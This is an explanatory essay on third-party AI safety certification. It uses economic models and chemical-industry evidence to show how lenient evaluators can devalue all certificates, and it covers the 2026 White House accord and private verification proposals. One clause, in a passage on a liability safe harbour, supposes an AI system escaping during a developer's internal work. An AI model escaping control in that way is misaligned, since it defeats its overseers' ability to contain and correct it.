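# How One Lenient Evaluator Can Devalue Everyone's AI Safety Certifications

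## What AI safety certifications are and who issues them

An AI safety certification is a finding by an outside party that an AI system, or the company that builds it, meets a stated safety standard. Buyers of electrical goods and organic food have relied on certificates for decades, but certificates are still rare for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, which only a handful of companies build. Most of what the public knows about the safety of these models comes from those companies, which publish their own test results and risk judgements and increasingly hire outsiders to check part of the work. An evaluator is anyone who judges whether an AI system or its developer is safe, including a developer judging itself.

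Customers, insurers and legislators act on evaluators' judgements, but almost none of them can repeat the tests. Evaluators differ in how strict they are, and readers who cannot tell a strict evaluator from a lenient one may trust both less. Careful work then loses some of its value. Whether this happens, and how badly, depends a good deal on how much readers can find out about evaluators and on who hires them.

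### From model card to accreditation

A model card is a short document that a developer publishes alongside a model. It typically covers the model's purpose, its results on standard tests and where it performs badly. A system card is longer and covers the product that people use, meaning the model together with its filters, tools and monitoring. For a frontier release, it usually includes tests for dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons. A risk report also draws a conclusion about how likely serious harm is, given the test results and the safeguards.

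All of these are self-assessments. They can contain a lot of information that nobody else could supply, because the developer holds the model's weights (the numbers that define it), the training records, the internal logs and the versions without safeguards. But a self-assessment cannot show that the developer chose the tests fairly, reported unfavorable results, or would have published a conclusion that stopped a profitable release.

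An outside evaluation is a test by people who do not work for the developer. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an explainer from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US policy group, argues that outsiders may have fewer conflicts of interest and may bring expertise that the company lacks. It also acknowledges that evaluators still struggle to build tests that reliably measure what they are supposed to measure, that nobody can easily foresee how people will use or misuse a system after release, and that experts agree little on which risks matter most. A clean outside evaluation therefore shows only that one team, with a given amount of access and time, did not find the problem it was looking for. A different team might have found it, because a model that fails at a task with clumsy instructions and no tools sometimes succeeds with better ones.

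An audit compares a company's conduct with a set of criteria. An AI auditor might check whether the company ran the tests it promised in its safety policy, whether its monitoring software was running, and whether anybody acted on the alarms. The auditor usually issues an attestation, a signed statement that a specified claim is accurate. The attestation's value depends heavily on the criteria, because an auditor can truthfully attest that a company kept its promises even if the company promised little.

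Certification adds a verdict on whether a company meets a standard, ideally one it did not write. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a recent joint offering from the American accountants' institute (AICPA) and the company AIUC. It pairs a SOC 2 examination, in which accountants report on a firm's controls, with certification to AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. The technical tests are repeated every quarter, which matters because AI systems change much faster than most things that are certified. Even so, a certificate covers only what the certifier examined. Desai warns that when major risks fall outside an assessment's scope, customers may mistake a limited finding for a broad endorsement. She runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in strict rules about who may do this work, but her point about scope holds regardless.

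Accreditation is the furthest removed from the developer because it assesses the certifier. An accreditation body examines whether a firm is competent and impartial enough to certify others. Accreditation gives readers some reason to trust the firm's verdicts in general, but it provides no information about any particular model, and an accredited firm can still misjudge one.

Evaluators who are more independent of the developer tend to have fewer conflicts of interest but also less access. A member of the public can put questions to a released model but cannot examine the logs, the unreleased versions or the model with its safeguards off. Professional evaluators have more access, but it is still limited. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), a newsletter from MINT Research, summarises an August 2026 technical report by thirty authors led by Andrew Trask of OpenMined, which works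 on privacy technology. Evaluators who test a proprietary model through its owner's interface have to hand over their test questions in readable form, so the owner could in principle prepare the model for them. The alternative is for evaluators to receive a copy of the weights, but they almost never do.

The same report describes a pilot that tried to avoid this problem. AVERI, an institute for AI auditing, tested Google's Gemini on questions that Google could not see, while code redactions and special hardware kept Google's secrets hidden from the evaluators. The pilot shows that outsiders can test a model without exposing their questions. But it left some things unverified, and according to MINT Research, the evaluators still had to place some trust in Google. If specialists with Google's cooperation could not verify everything, an ordinary reader has little hope of checking a system card.

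### Leniency and calibration

A lenient evaluator passes unsafe systems more often than a careful evaluator would. Suppose two evaluators each examine 100 systems, 10 of which are unsafe, meaning they will cause a serious incident. Both evaluators pass all 90 safe systems, but the careful one also passes 1 of the 10 unsafe systems, while the lenient one passes 6.

A system that passes the careful evaluator then has a 1 in 91 chance of being unsafe, or about 1.1%. A system that passes the lenient evaluator has a 6 in 96 chance, or about 6.3%. If a reader knows that a system passed but not which evaluator passed it, the chance is 7 in 187, or about 3.7%. The careful evaluator's pass is now less reassuring to that reader, even though the careful evaluator has changed nothing.

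An evaluator is well calibrated if its stated risks match what happens, so that cases it rates at 1% go wrong about 1% of the time. If both evaluators print "about 1% risk" on their certificates, the careful one is well calibrated and the lenient one is not. But leniency and poor calibration are separate faults. The lenient evaluator could print "about 6%" and be perfectly calibrated, and readers could then decide whether 6% was tolerable, which they can't do with a certificate that shows only a pass.

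Checking anyone's calibration takes a long record, which frontier AI does not have. Suppose a developer rates each of twenty releases at 1% risk, and nothing goes wrong with any of them. If 1% was right, the chance of no failures was about 82%. If the true risk was 5% per release, the chance was still about 36%. The twenty releases therefore favour the lower figure by only a little more than two to one. Even that ratio assumes that the releases are independent and that somebody would notice every failure. Calibration is harder still to check for catastrophic risks, because nobody wants to let catastrophes happen in order to gather the data.

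An evaluator may pass a system that deserved to fail because of honest optimism, low effort or fraud. An optimistic evaluator does the work and believes the verdict, but interprets ambiguous results favorably. If the model misbehaved in 3 runs out of 100, for example, the evaluator might attribute this to a bug in the test setup. A low-effort evaluator runs few tests, gives the model poor tools or stops at the first clean result. The written verdict may describe those tests accurately but has little evidence behind it. A fraudulent evaluator knowingly lies, such as by inventing a test or signing a claim they believe to be wrong.

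A reader who sees only the certificate cannot distinguish honest optimism, low effort and fraud. Low effort shows in the evaluator's working papers, for anyone allowed to read them. Fraud leaves a gap between what the evaluator knew and what they signed, and courts have long experience of looking for such gaps. Honest optimism may leave neither kind of evidence, and it is hard to deter because optimistic evaluators do not think they are doing anything wrong. Below, "lenient" covers honest optimism, low effort and ordinary bias towards a client, but not fraud, which is a separate charge that requires evidence of what the evaluator knew.

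### The White House accord

Outside checks on frontier developers drew much more attention in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents broke into other companies' systems, and about 73% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 17 to 20 September worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new official term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, which leaves out Microsoft and Amazon.

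The "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" is a single page plus a page of signatures. It commits each company to four layers of controls and audits. First, the company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their makers intend) during training and deployment, with particular attention to cybersecurity and to biological and chemical threats, and ensures that its models do not hack into systems. Second, an internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as worded in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people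 and sees that the company deals with what they find.

"As intended" refers to the company's own intentions, so the auditor checks whether the controls work the way the company meant them to. An auditor could give a clean report on a monitoring system that works as designed but was designed to do too little. The third layer does not require the auditor to judge whether the model is safe to release. The auditor's findings go to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires anyone to publish them. A customer comparing two signatories may therefore learn only that each has an auditor.

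Desai points out that the accord does not define a qualified assessor, specify what independence requires or include a rule on conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore both keep the promise through assessments of vastly different rigour, and one of them might hire a firm that had helped design the controls under review. Technical evaluators understand how models behave and how attackers work, while assurance professionals understand controls and evidence. In Desai's view, neither background automatically qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system. Evaluators have begun to draft their own terms, including the AEF-1 standard and a scale of assurance levels, but the signatories have not bound themselves to any particular set.

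The promises are voluntary. Trump called them "morally binding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, notes that nobody announced a way to enforce them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the accord as deliberately light-touch, a formal version of industry self-regulation. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and accepted that it may in time make sense to "codify these steps into laws or regulations" (Webindia123, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence*, 2026).

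The September text had no dates. Those came on 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company will form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By the same day it will announce how it plans to put its technical controls in place. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have their independent board committees meet by then to review compliance. (The statement names SpaceX where the accord had xAI; Elon Musk leads both.)

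Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Oddly, the companies are also to hire auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for the controls the auditors will check. An auditor hired early might use that month to press for stronger standards, but the company is at least as likely to settle the standards and the terms of the audit together, while already paying the auditor.

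### Laws and bills on outside assessment

Several legislatures have considered going further than a voluntary promise. The American proposals mostly rely on independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses to check developers against safety outcomes. Their supporters argue that such bodies know the technology better than an agency would and that competition keeps them up to date. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay critical of current IVO proposals, describes the status of the main ones. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that reached the US House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to retain licensed IVOs, which would audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. Its prospects looked poor at the end of September, when Duball reported that Trump still opposed federal AI legislation and that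 Congress was at an impasse. California's SB 813, which failed in this year's session, would have given developers protection from injury lawsuits if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the state attorney general. Connecticut passed a law in the spring that includes a multiyear pilot in which the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs. Their certification would help a company in court without fully protecting it. In the European Union, the AI Act of 2024 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for serious risks, but providers may do this themselves. Those that sign a voluntary code of practice, which they can follow to show that they comply, commit to using independent external evaluators unless the model is about as safe as one that has already been fully assessed, or unless they search for a qualified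 evaluator and find none. The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Outside assessment is mandatory mainly for other kinds of AI, such as some biometric systems and AI inside products like medical devices.

Government bodies could also evaluate AI systems, alongside private firms. OpenAI has proposed a federal framework under which CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would have to evaluate frontier models before release. In a critique of the plan, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that CAISI could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The strength of the check would thus depend on whether CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release. The plan also assumes that a new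 industry of private assessors will be built from scratch. The Institute suggests that government assessors could be both quicker and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers to examine.

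## The view that all safety claims share one reputation

When readers cannot tell a strict evaluator's pass from a lenient one's, every certificate is worth as much as the average one, and in that sense all safety claims share one reputation. The theory behind this view comes from economists' work on used cars and corrupt officials, and the most detailed evidence comes from studies of American chemical plants.

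### Used cars and lemons

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, asked what happens to trade when sellers know more than buyers. The owner of a used car knows whether it is a lemon, American slang for a bad car. Buyers can't tell, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. That price is more than a lemon is worth but less than a good car is worth, so owners of good cars keep them. The average car on offer is then worse, buyers offer less, and the owners of the next-best cars drop out too.

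In Akerlof's main example, the market disappears. Car quality, x, is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at x and a buyer values it at 1.5x, so every car has a price that would suit both sides. But at any single price p, only owners who value their cars at less than p will sell. The average quality on offer is therefore p/2, which is worth only 0.75p to a buyer, so nobody buys at any price. The collapse depends on these numbers, and trade could continue if buyers valued cars at more than twice what owners did.

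Akerlof's more general point also applies to safety claims. When buyers judge by a market-wide average, "the returns for good quality accrue mainly to the entire group". A careful seller pays the full cost of care but gets only a small part of the benefit, while a careless one saves money and spreads the damage over everyone. Akerlof counted both the money that cheated buyers lose and the honest trade that never happens as costs of dishonesty. He also extended the argument to certifiers. Employers rely on schools to vouch for talent they can't observe, so even able students lose out when employers distrust their school.

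Frontier developers differ from car owners in two ways. If customers undervalue certificates, a developer with a safe model would probably release it anyway and stop paying for strict evaluation, rather than keep it off the market. A developer also may not know whether its model is safe, whereas the owner of a lemon knows it is a lemon.

### A worked example

Suppose 100 developers seek certification and 60 of them are safe. A strict evaluator passes 95% of safe developers and 10% of unsafe ones. A lenient evaluator also passes 95% of safe developers, but it passes 80% of unsafe ones. If the strict evaluator handles everybody, it certifies 57 safe developers and 4 unsafe ones. A certified developer then has a 57 in 61 chance of being safe, or about 93%. This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

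P(safe | pass) = (0.6 × 0.95) / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.10) ≈ 0.93

Now suppose that a quarter of the developers, chosen at random, use the lenient evaluator, and that readers see only the word "certified". Of the 40 unsafe developers, 30 go to the strict evaluator, which passes 3, and 10 go to the lenient one, which passes 8. Eleven unsafe developers are now certified, and the chance that a certified developer is safe is 84%.

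Developers do not choose evaluators at random, though. An unsafe developer gains much more from a lenient evaluator than a safe one does, since its chance of passing rises from 10% to 80%. If every unsafe developer goes to the lenient evaluator and every safe one goes to the strict evaluator, 32 unsafe developers get certificates, and a certified developer has a 64% chance of being safe.

| Who uses the lenient evaluator | Safe developers certified | Unsafe developers certified | Chance that a certified developer is safe |
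|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 57 | 4 | 93% |
| A random 25% | 57 | 11 | 84% |
| A random 40% | 57 | 15 | 79% |
| All 40 unsafe developers, no safe ones | 57 | 32 | 64% |

The lenient evaluator has 40 clients in both of the last two rows, so the drop from 79% to 64% comes entirely from adverse selection, the tendency of the worst candidates to seek out the easiest evaluator. When 64% of certified developers are safe, a reader learns hardly anything from a certificate, because 60% of developers were safe to begin with.

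This last case assumes that unsafe developers know their models are unsafe. Those who wrongly believe their models are safe would have less reason to avoid the strict evaluator, and the figure would be between 64% and 79%. But a developer doesn't need to know whether its model is safe if it can consult several evaluators and publish only the best verdict, a practice known as ratings shopping.

When a random quarter of developers use the lenient evaluator, a strict pass means a developer is 93% likely to be safe and a lenient pass means 64%, but readers put both at 84%. The strict evaluator's clients therefore lose about 10 points of credibility, and the lenient evaluator's clients gain about 20. A customer who will only use a model that is at least 90% likely to be safe now rejects all 57 safe developers because 7 more unsafe ones passed.

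Both evaluators pass safe developers equally often, so if strict evaluation costs more and earns the same certificate, a safe developer has no commercial reason to buy it. If all the safe developers also switch to the lenient evaluator, a pass still means a 64% chance that the developer is safe, but no strict evaluator stays in business. This is the closest parallel to good cars leaving the market in Akerlof's model.

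Readers' estimates also depend on how common they think leniency is, which may differ from how common it actually is. A reader who thinks 5% of developers use a lenient evaluator will estimate 91% after seeing a pass. If a scandal leads the same reader to think the share is 25%, the estimate drops to 84%, even if nothing else has changed.

Naming the evaluator on the certificate undoes the damage, provided that readers know which evaluator is strict. In the case where all the unsafe developers had gone to the lenient evaluator, a strict certificate would now show that a developer was certainly safe, and a lenient one that it was certainly unsafe. But no unsafe developer would pay for a certificate that revealed it was unsafe, so the lenient evaluator would lose its customers. They would all apply to the strict evaluator instead, which would pass 4 of the 40, and a developer with a strict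 certificate would again have a 93% chance of being safe.

### How a bad reputation outlasts its cause

The worked example holds the evaluators' conduct fixed. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1993), a working paper that became a journal article in 1996, lets conduct respond to reputation. Tirole argued that a group's reputation matters only when outsiders observe individuals imperfectly. If outsiders could see each member's full record, they would ignore the group, and if they could see none of it, no member would have a reason to protect the group's reputation.

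In Tirole's model, an agent meets a new employer in each period. The employer can offer a valuable task, which goes badly if the agent cheats, or a lesser task on which cheating does less harm. Some agents never cheat and some always do. The rest are opportunists, who weigh the immediate gain from cheating against the better work that a clean record brings. An employer may learn that an agent has cheated before, but cannot be sure that an agent with no known offence is honest, and so judges that agent by what agents in general are like.

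This can settle in either of two ways. If most agents are honest, employers trust anyone without a known offence, so opportunists behave honestly to keep a clean record. If most agents cheat, employers distrust even people with no known offence. Opportunists then gain little from a clean record, so they cheat too, which justifies the distrust.

A single bad period can push the group from honesty into corruption. Tirole supposed that the gain from cheating rises temporarily, one time. Opportunists who cheat during that period have stained records afterward, so they have less to lose by cheating again. Newcomers have clean records, but employers can't tell that they are new and suspect them along with everyone else. If the old cheats retire slowly enough, newcomers have no reason to stay honest either, and the corruption continues after everyone who started it has left. A brief crackdown does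 not reverse this, because employers first need to see honest conduct for some minimum number of periods. Tirole presented this as a suggestive example, not as proof that corruption generally rises faster than it falls. Tirole also derived the conditions under which a group can rebuild its reputation.

Evaluators could take the place of Tirole's agents, and customers the place of his employers. Customers would choose between relying on a certificate, which corresponds to the more valuable task, and using the AI model only where little can go wrong. Once customers had learned that certificates meant little, they would give a new, careful evaluator no more credit than the rest, and it might cut back its testing. AI assurance seems vulnerable to this because hardly any evaluator has a long record. But Tirole's newcomers suffer because employers cannot see that they are new. Anyone can look up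 when an audit firm opened, and for now there are few enough firms to remember, so the problem would affect only evaluators whose customers didn't check.

### The reputation commons and chemical accidents

In a 2002 book chapter, the management scholars King, Lenox and Barnett argued that firms in an industry can share a reputation much as herders share a pasture. They called this a reputation commons. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King (2008) restate the test for a commons, which is whether one firm's conduct affects how observers judge another.

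Outsiders may also penalise a whole industry because they cannot work out who is to blame. The US government once charged all chemical producers a fee to clean up toxic dumps because it could not tell which of them had contributed. Investors do something similar. Barnett and King cite a 1985 study by Jarrell and Peltzman, in which the shares of 50 rivals fell by 1% after one company's drug recall. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company that issued the recall.

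In *Industry Self-Regulation as a Solution to the Reputation Commons Problem*, Yue and Ingram give three reasons why reputations spread like this. Firms in the same industry use similar methods, outsiders find it hard to tell them apart, and people overestimate how typical an extreme event is. Spreading the blame can be reasonable when firms use similar methods. If two AI evaluators run the same published tests and one misses a danger, that is evidence that the other would have missed it too.

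People who hold this view disagree about how much harm one bad member can do. *Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies*, which draws on the European chlorine industry, argues that industry reputation is increasingly a "weak link" good. Economists use that term for a shared good whose level depends on the weakest contributor, as a dyke protects a town only up to the height of its lowest point. One bad evaluator does less harm in the worked example above, because a certificate's value there is an average across evaluators. A lenient evaluator with a random 1% of the clients would lower the value of a pass by less than half a point. An evaluator that small could badly hurt the others only if its failure were memorable enough to change what people believe about evaluators in general.

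The chemical industry had such a failure on 3 December 1984, when gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Managers at other companies said afterwards that the public and insurers had turned against all chemical companies. In late 1989 the industry's American trade association launched Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes that every member had to adopt. Firms opened their plants to visitors, briefed local officials and bought a lot of advertising.

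Barnett and King tested whether accidents at one firm hurt the others, and whether Bhopal and Responsible Care made a difference. They took 735 publicly traded firms with chemical operations in the United States and searched news archives for accidents between 1980 and 2000 that injured or killed somebody. They excluded Bhopal itself and any accident that coincided with other company news, which left 92. For each accident, they compared every other firm's share price over the following five days with the price they would expect from that firm's usual relationship to the stock market.

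On average, the firms that had the accidents lost about 1% of their value. Other firms with plants in the same line of business lost an average of about 0.3% per accident before Bhopal, about 1.1% between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, and a negligible amount after that.

The 0.3% rests on very few accidents, because only about 4% of the observations come from before Bhopal. Much else also changed around 1990, including new federal rules on reporting toxic emissions. Barnett and King checked whether the effect had simply faded as people forgot Bhopal, and found no significant evidence that it had.

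A comparison between members and non-members is more persuasive, because it does not depend only on dates. Before Responsible Care, an accident at a member of the trade association cost other firms about 0.8 percentage points more than an accident at a non-member. This difference disappeared once the programme existed. But members were no better protected than non-members from accidents at other firms, so membership did not persuade investors that a firm was safer than its rivals. Responsible Care required no outside verification in those years, and a certificate that required it might have done better.

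Barnett and King suspect that openness explains the result. If neighbours and investors already know what goes on inside a plant, they learn less from an accident. They cite Slovic and Weber, who observed that a train wreck may cause little public alarm, while a small mishap in an unfamiliar system, such as a nuclear waste store, can cause a great deal because people take it as a warning of worse. Frontier AI is at least as unfamiliar as a waste store, which suggests that the reputational damage from an early failure there would spread further than the damage from another chemical spill. But Barnett and King did not measure how much members disclosed, so openness remains a plausible guess.

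Share prices cannot show that investors failed to tell firms apart. An investor might know that a company's plants were safe and still sell its shares, expecting the government to impose costly new rules on the whole industry. Another firm's accident hurts the company either way, but better information about its own safety would help only if investors sold because they didn't know its plants were safe.

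### Whether the members of Responsible Care improved

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), found no sign in pollution data that Responsible Care made its members safer, which would be the simplest explanation for the smaller losses. They followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 chemical firms from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions that plants must report to the US Environmental Protection Agency. They weighted each chemical by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect for its size and line of business.

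Firms that polluted more than their peers and firms in dirtier lines of business were more likely to belong to the programme. Members cleaned up no faster than non-members. In the simpler analyses, members improved more slowly, but the difference was not statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade.

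The programme's design makes this unsurprising. Its codes listed more than 100 management practices but did not say how much pollution a firm had to cut. Firms assessed their own progress, and by the time of the study the association had never expelled anyone for falling short. King and Lenox describe how such a scheme can become a smoke screen. Without a common code, firms would respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders could learn something from the differences. A common code hides those differences, which benefits the worst firms.

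There are also innocent explanations. Members may have reported their emissions more honestly and so looked dirtier by comparison. The study also measured emissions, not accidents, so it could have missed improvements in members' accident safety.

In Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, King noted that losses to other firms shrank while members cut pollution no faster than anyone else, and he worried that programmes like this one may win "undue credence" from regulators and the public. This complicates the idea that lenient members simply use up a shared reputation, because an industry can also repair its reputation without improving its conduct. In AI, a joint certification scheme could raise trust in careful and careless developers alike, and the careless would have more to gain.

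Responsible Care later changed. In *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, the Duke Chronicle's 2002 report on the dispute, a defender of the programme said that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a mandatory security programme included third-party verification. According to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a federal report credited King and Lenox's research with directly helping the programme achieve its promise.

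Yue and Ingram describe a group that did discipline its members, a club of commercial banks called the New York Clearing House Association. The problem was severe for banks because, in a panic, depositors who feared for one bank withdrew their money from others. The club could inspect its members' affairs, punish them and expel them, and Yue and Ingram conclude that it limited the spread of panic. It also had advantages that AI companies may lack, including a close-knit membership and looser antitrust limits on what competitors could do together.

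### What the view needs to be true

The argument that leniency devalues everyone's certificates assumes that readers cannot or do not tell evaluators apart. King and Lenox cite chemical industry polls in which only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished individual companies from the industry as a whole. Those neighbours had a strong reason to pay attention and could see more. An insurer or a bank choosing an AI model is more like them than like the general public.

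A well-known company may still not be judged on its own record. Yue and Ingram point out that Nike and Starbucks faced boycotts over working conditions that were better than their competitors'. Activists sometimes prefer such targets because a responsible company is more likely to give in. The chemical industry had hundreds of firms, most of them obscure, whereas frontier AI has a handful of developers whose names are in the news every week. That should make the developers easier to tell apart, but it helps less with their evaluators, whom few customers could name. The White House accord does not require anyone to publish what the auditors find, so it does not help customers distinguish them. Experiments on how people generalise from one AI system to another give more direct evidence about readers of safety claims.

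Readers can undo most of the damage even if they know fairly little about who issued a certificate, though not for every developer. In the worst case of the worked example, every unsafe developer uses the lenient evaluator, and a developer that passes has a 64% chance of being safe. If readers guess which evaluator issued a certificate and are right four times in five, a developer whose certificate they attribute to the strict evaluator has an 88% chance of being safe. If they are right nine times in ten, the chance is 94%. But readers who are right four times in five also mistake a fifth of the strict certificates for lenient ones, and they give those developers only a 31% chance of being safe.

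Careful evaluators could still face collective penalties even if readers were better informed. After one evaluator's failure, a legislature may impose the same rules on all of them, and an insurer may find it cheaper to exclude AI risks than to study who certified what. After Bhopal, one broker said the disaster had given underwriters "an excuse to say no", and they said no even to chemical businesses that posed no danger to the public.

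## The view that reputation separates careful evaluators from lenient ones

Developers pay for an outside verdict so that other people will believe it. An evaluator that passes unsafe systems therefore damages the credibility it sells, and once a scandal exposes it, its clients should move to stricter rivals. In the worked example above, safe developers had no commercial reason to pay for strict evaluation because readers saw only the word "certified". If readers know which evaluator issued a certificate and how that evaluator's past verdicts turned out, the strict evaluator's clients win back the customer who insists on 90% confidence, and the strict evaluator can charge them for that.

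The main proposals for AI combine competition among private evaluators with a government licence that an evaluator can lose, so they do not rely on reputation alone.

### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose that governments make AI companies buy oversight from licensed private regulators. Besides evaluating their clients' systems, these regulators could write rules, impose fines and build monitoring software. Hadfield is an academic, and Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would be one of the buyers.

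The government first sets the outcome it wants. This can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as keeping the public confident that the roads are safe. It then licenses any private regulator that can show its methods achieve that outcome. Every company must hire a licensed regulator but may choose which one and may switch. The government keeps checking results, for example by comparing the accident rates of different regulators' clients, and it can attach conditions to a poor regulator's licence, suspend it or revoke it.

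Private regulators in this scheme compete on cost and efficiency. The licence is meant to guarantee that they all protect the public well enough, so they are not supposed to compete on that. A company can safely pick the cheapest one only if the government's checks ensure that every licensed regulator meets that standard.

Hadfield and Clark also sketch how this would work for frontier models that might help someone build a biological weapon. The government would announce a date by which developers must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks a model to find its weaknesses. An expert group would license companies whose work justifies "high confidence" that the best known attacks cannot get the model to give terrorists meaningful help with certain toxins. The group would decide what counts as high confidence and revise its view as it re-examined the licensees. But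 the experts would have no accident rate to consult and would mostly be judging methods, so they would find it about as hard as any other reader to tell a strict evaluator from a lenient one.

### Private governance and the IVO model

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) builds on this idea but makes it voluntary. A legislature sets up a commission to license private bodies that are technically and legally credible and independent of the industry. Each body publishes its own safety and security standards. A developer that opts in chooses a body, meets its standards and submits to an annual audit.

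In return, the developer gets a safe harbour: people harmed by someone else's misuse of its model cannot sue it for their injuries or losses. The protection does not cover a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or harm from the developer's own use of a model, such as when a system escapes during internal work. The private body can withdraw the protection from a developer that breaks its rules. The commission reviews each body periodically and can revoke the licence of one that was negligent, for instance by ignoring a client's violations.

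Fathom, a non-profit where Ball was a fellow when he wrote the paper, promotes the IVO model that most of the American bills rely on. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a model in which government sets outcome-based standards, licensed IVOs compete to verify that AI systems meet them, and developers opt in. The developer, the tester and the standard-setter are therefore separate. *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*, Fathom's account of a February 2026 workshop, says developers might gain an advantage over competitors, legal certainty and protection from lawsuits, and insurance cover.

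Fathom sponsored California's SB 813, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed a weaker version on 9 September 2026, without the protection from lawsuits that early versions included. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until 2028 to write criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for removing them. Nobody has to hire an IVO. If a developer is sued, an audit that followed the state's identified standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The January version, described in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), would have had IVOs certify models and decertify those that fell short, but the final text drops both duties.

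### Why several evaluators might outperform one regulator

Ball asks how many other goods as valuable as this one a society would leave to a monopoly. A single AI agency would attract lobbying from everyone whose income AI threatens, including lawyers, doctors and universities, and any of them might persuade it to slow AI down. The agency might also be underfunded. Ball's example is the US bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips, which has struggled with inadequate funding and old computer systems even though both parties often support its work.

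Hadfield and Clark are more concerned with inventing better ways to check AI models. AI companies spend billions making models more capable, while hardly anyone can make money from improving oversight. A market for oversight would give investors a reason to fund better tools and engineers a reason to leave AI companies to build them. Several methods could also be used at once. In one illustration, seven private regulators oversee facial recognition. Three audit the training data, three run statistical tests on the results, and one convenes panels of people who deliberate like a jury. Each country licenses the regulators whose methods it trusts.

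Competitors would also have a reason to watch one another and expose cheating. And a government that now has to supervise 1,000 companies could supervise five or ten private regulators instead. This last advantage doesn't apply to frontier models, because they have only about five developers.

Fathom expects competition among IVOs to produce a "race to the top" in the quality of evaluations. This is hard to reconcile with Hadfield and Clark's scheme, in which companies choose evaluators on cost and efficiency. Competition improves quality only if the people choosing an evaluator reward strictness, and evidence on whether they do has to come from older markets. In an earlier version of the proposal, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), Clark and Hadfield acknowledged that without strong oversight, private regulators might compete only by lowering their standards.

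### When leniency does not pay

The argument from reputation can be written as an inequality. A lenient verdict does not pay when

G < p × L

Here G is what the evaluator gains from the verdict, p is the probability that somebody exposes it, and L is the future income the evaluator would then lose, in today's money. A firm's reputational capital is the income it can expect because people trust it, and L is the part of that capital at stake.

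Suppose an evaluator earns $5 million a year in profit. With a 10% discount rate, that income is worth $50 million today if it continues indefinitely. A developer with an unsafe model offers a $2 million fee, which the evaluator will get only if it passes the model. Cursory testing costs $0.5 million, so G is $1.5 million. If exposure would drive away half the evaluator's business, L is $25 million, and leniency is profitable only if the chance of exposure is below 6%.

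That chance depends on at least two others. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the model fails in public and, if it does, a 20% chance that people trace the failure to a careless evaluation. Then p is 10%, the expected loss is $2.5 million, and the evaluator is better off turning the client away. If the chance of tracing the failure is only 10%, the expected loss falls to $1.25 million and the evaluator is better off being lenient.

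An evaluator that is often lenient faces a different calculation, because it can lose its reputation only once. With fifteen such clients, it gains $22.5 million. If each lenient verdict independently has a 10% chance of exposure, there is a 79% chance that at least one is exposed, and the expected loss is about $19.9 million. The risk to its reputation may therefore not deter a firm that is routinely lenient, even though it would deter an occasional lapse.

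The inequality also assumes that the evaluator knows it is being lenient. An evaluator that is honestly too optimistic will not be deterred, but reputation could still push it out of the market. Customers who see its verdicts proved wrong will leave regardless of its motives, and more careful firms will take its place. This is a strength of the view, since an inspector or a court would find little evidence against such a firm.

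### What the argument needs

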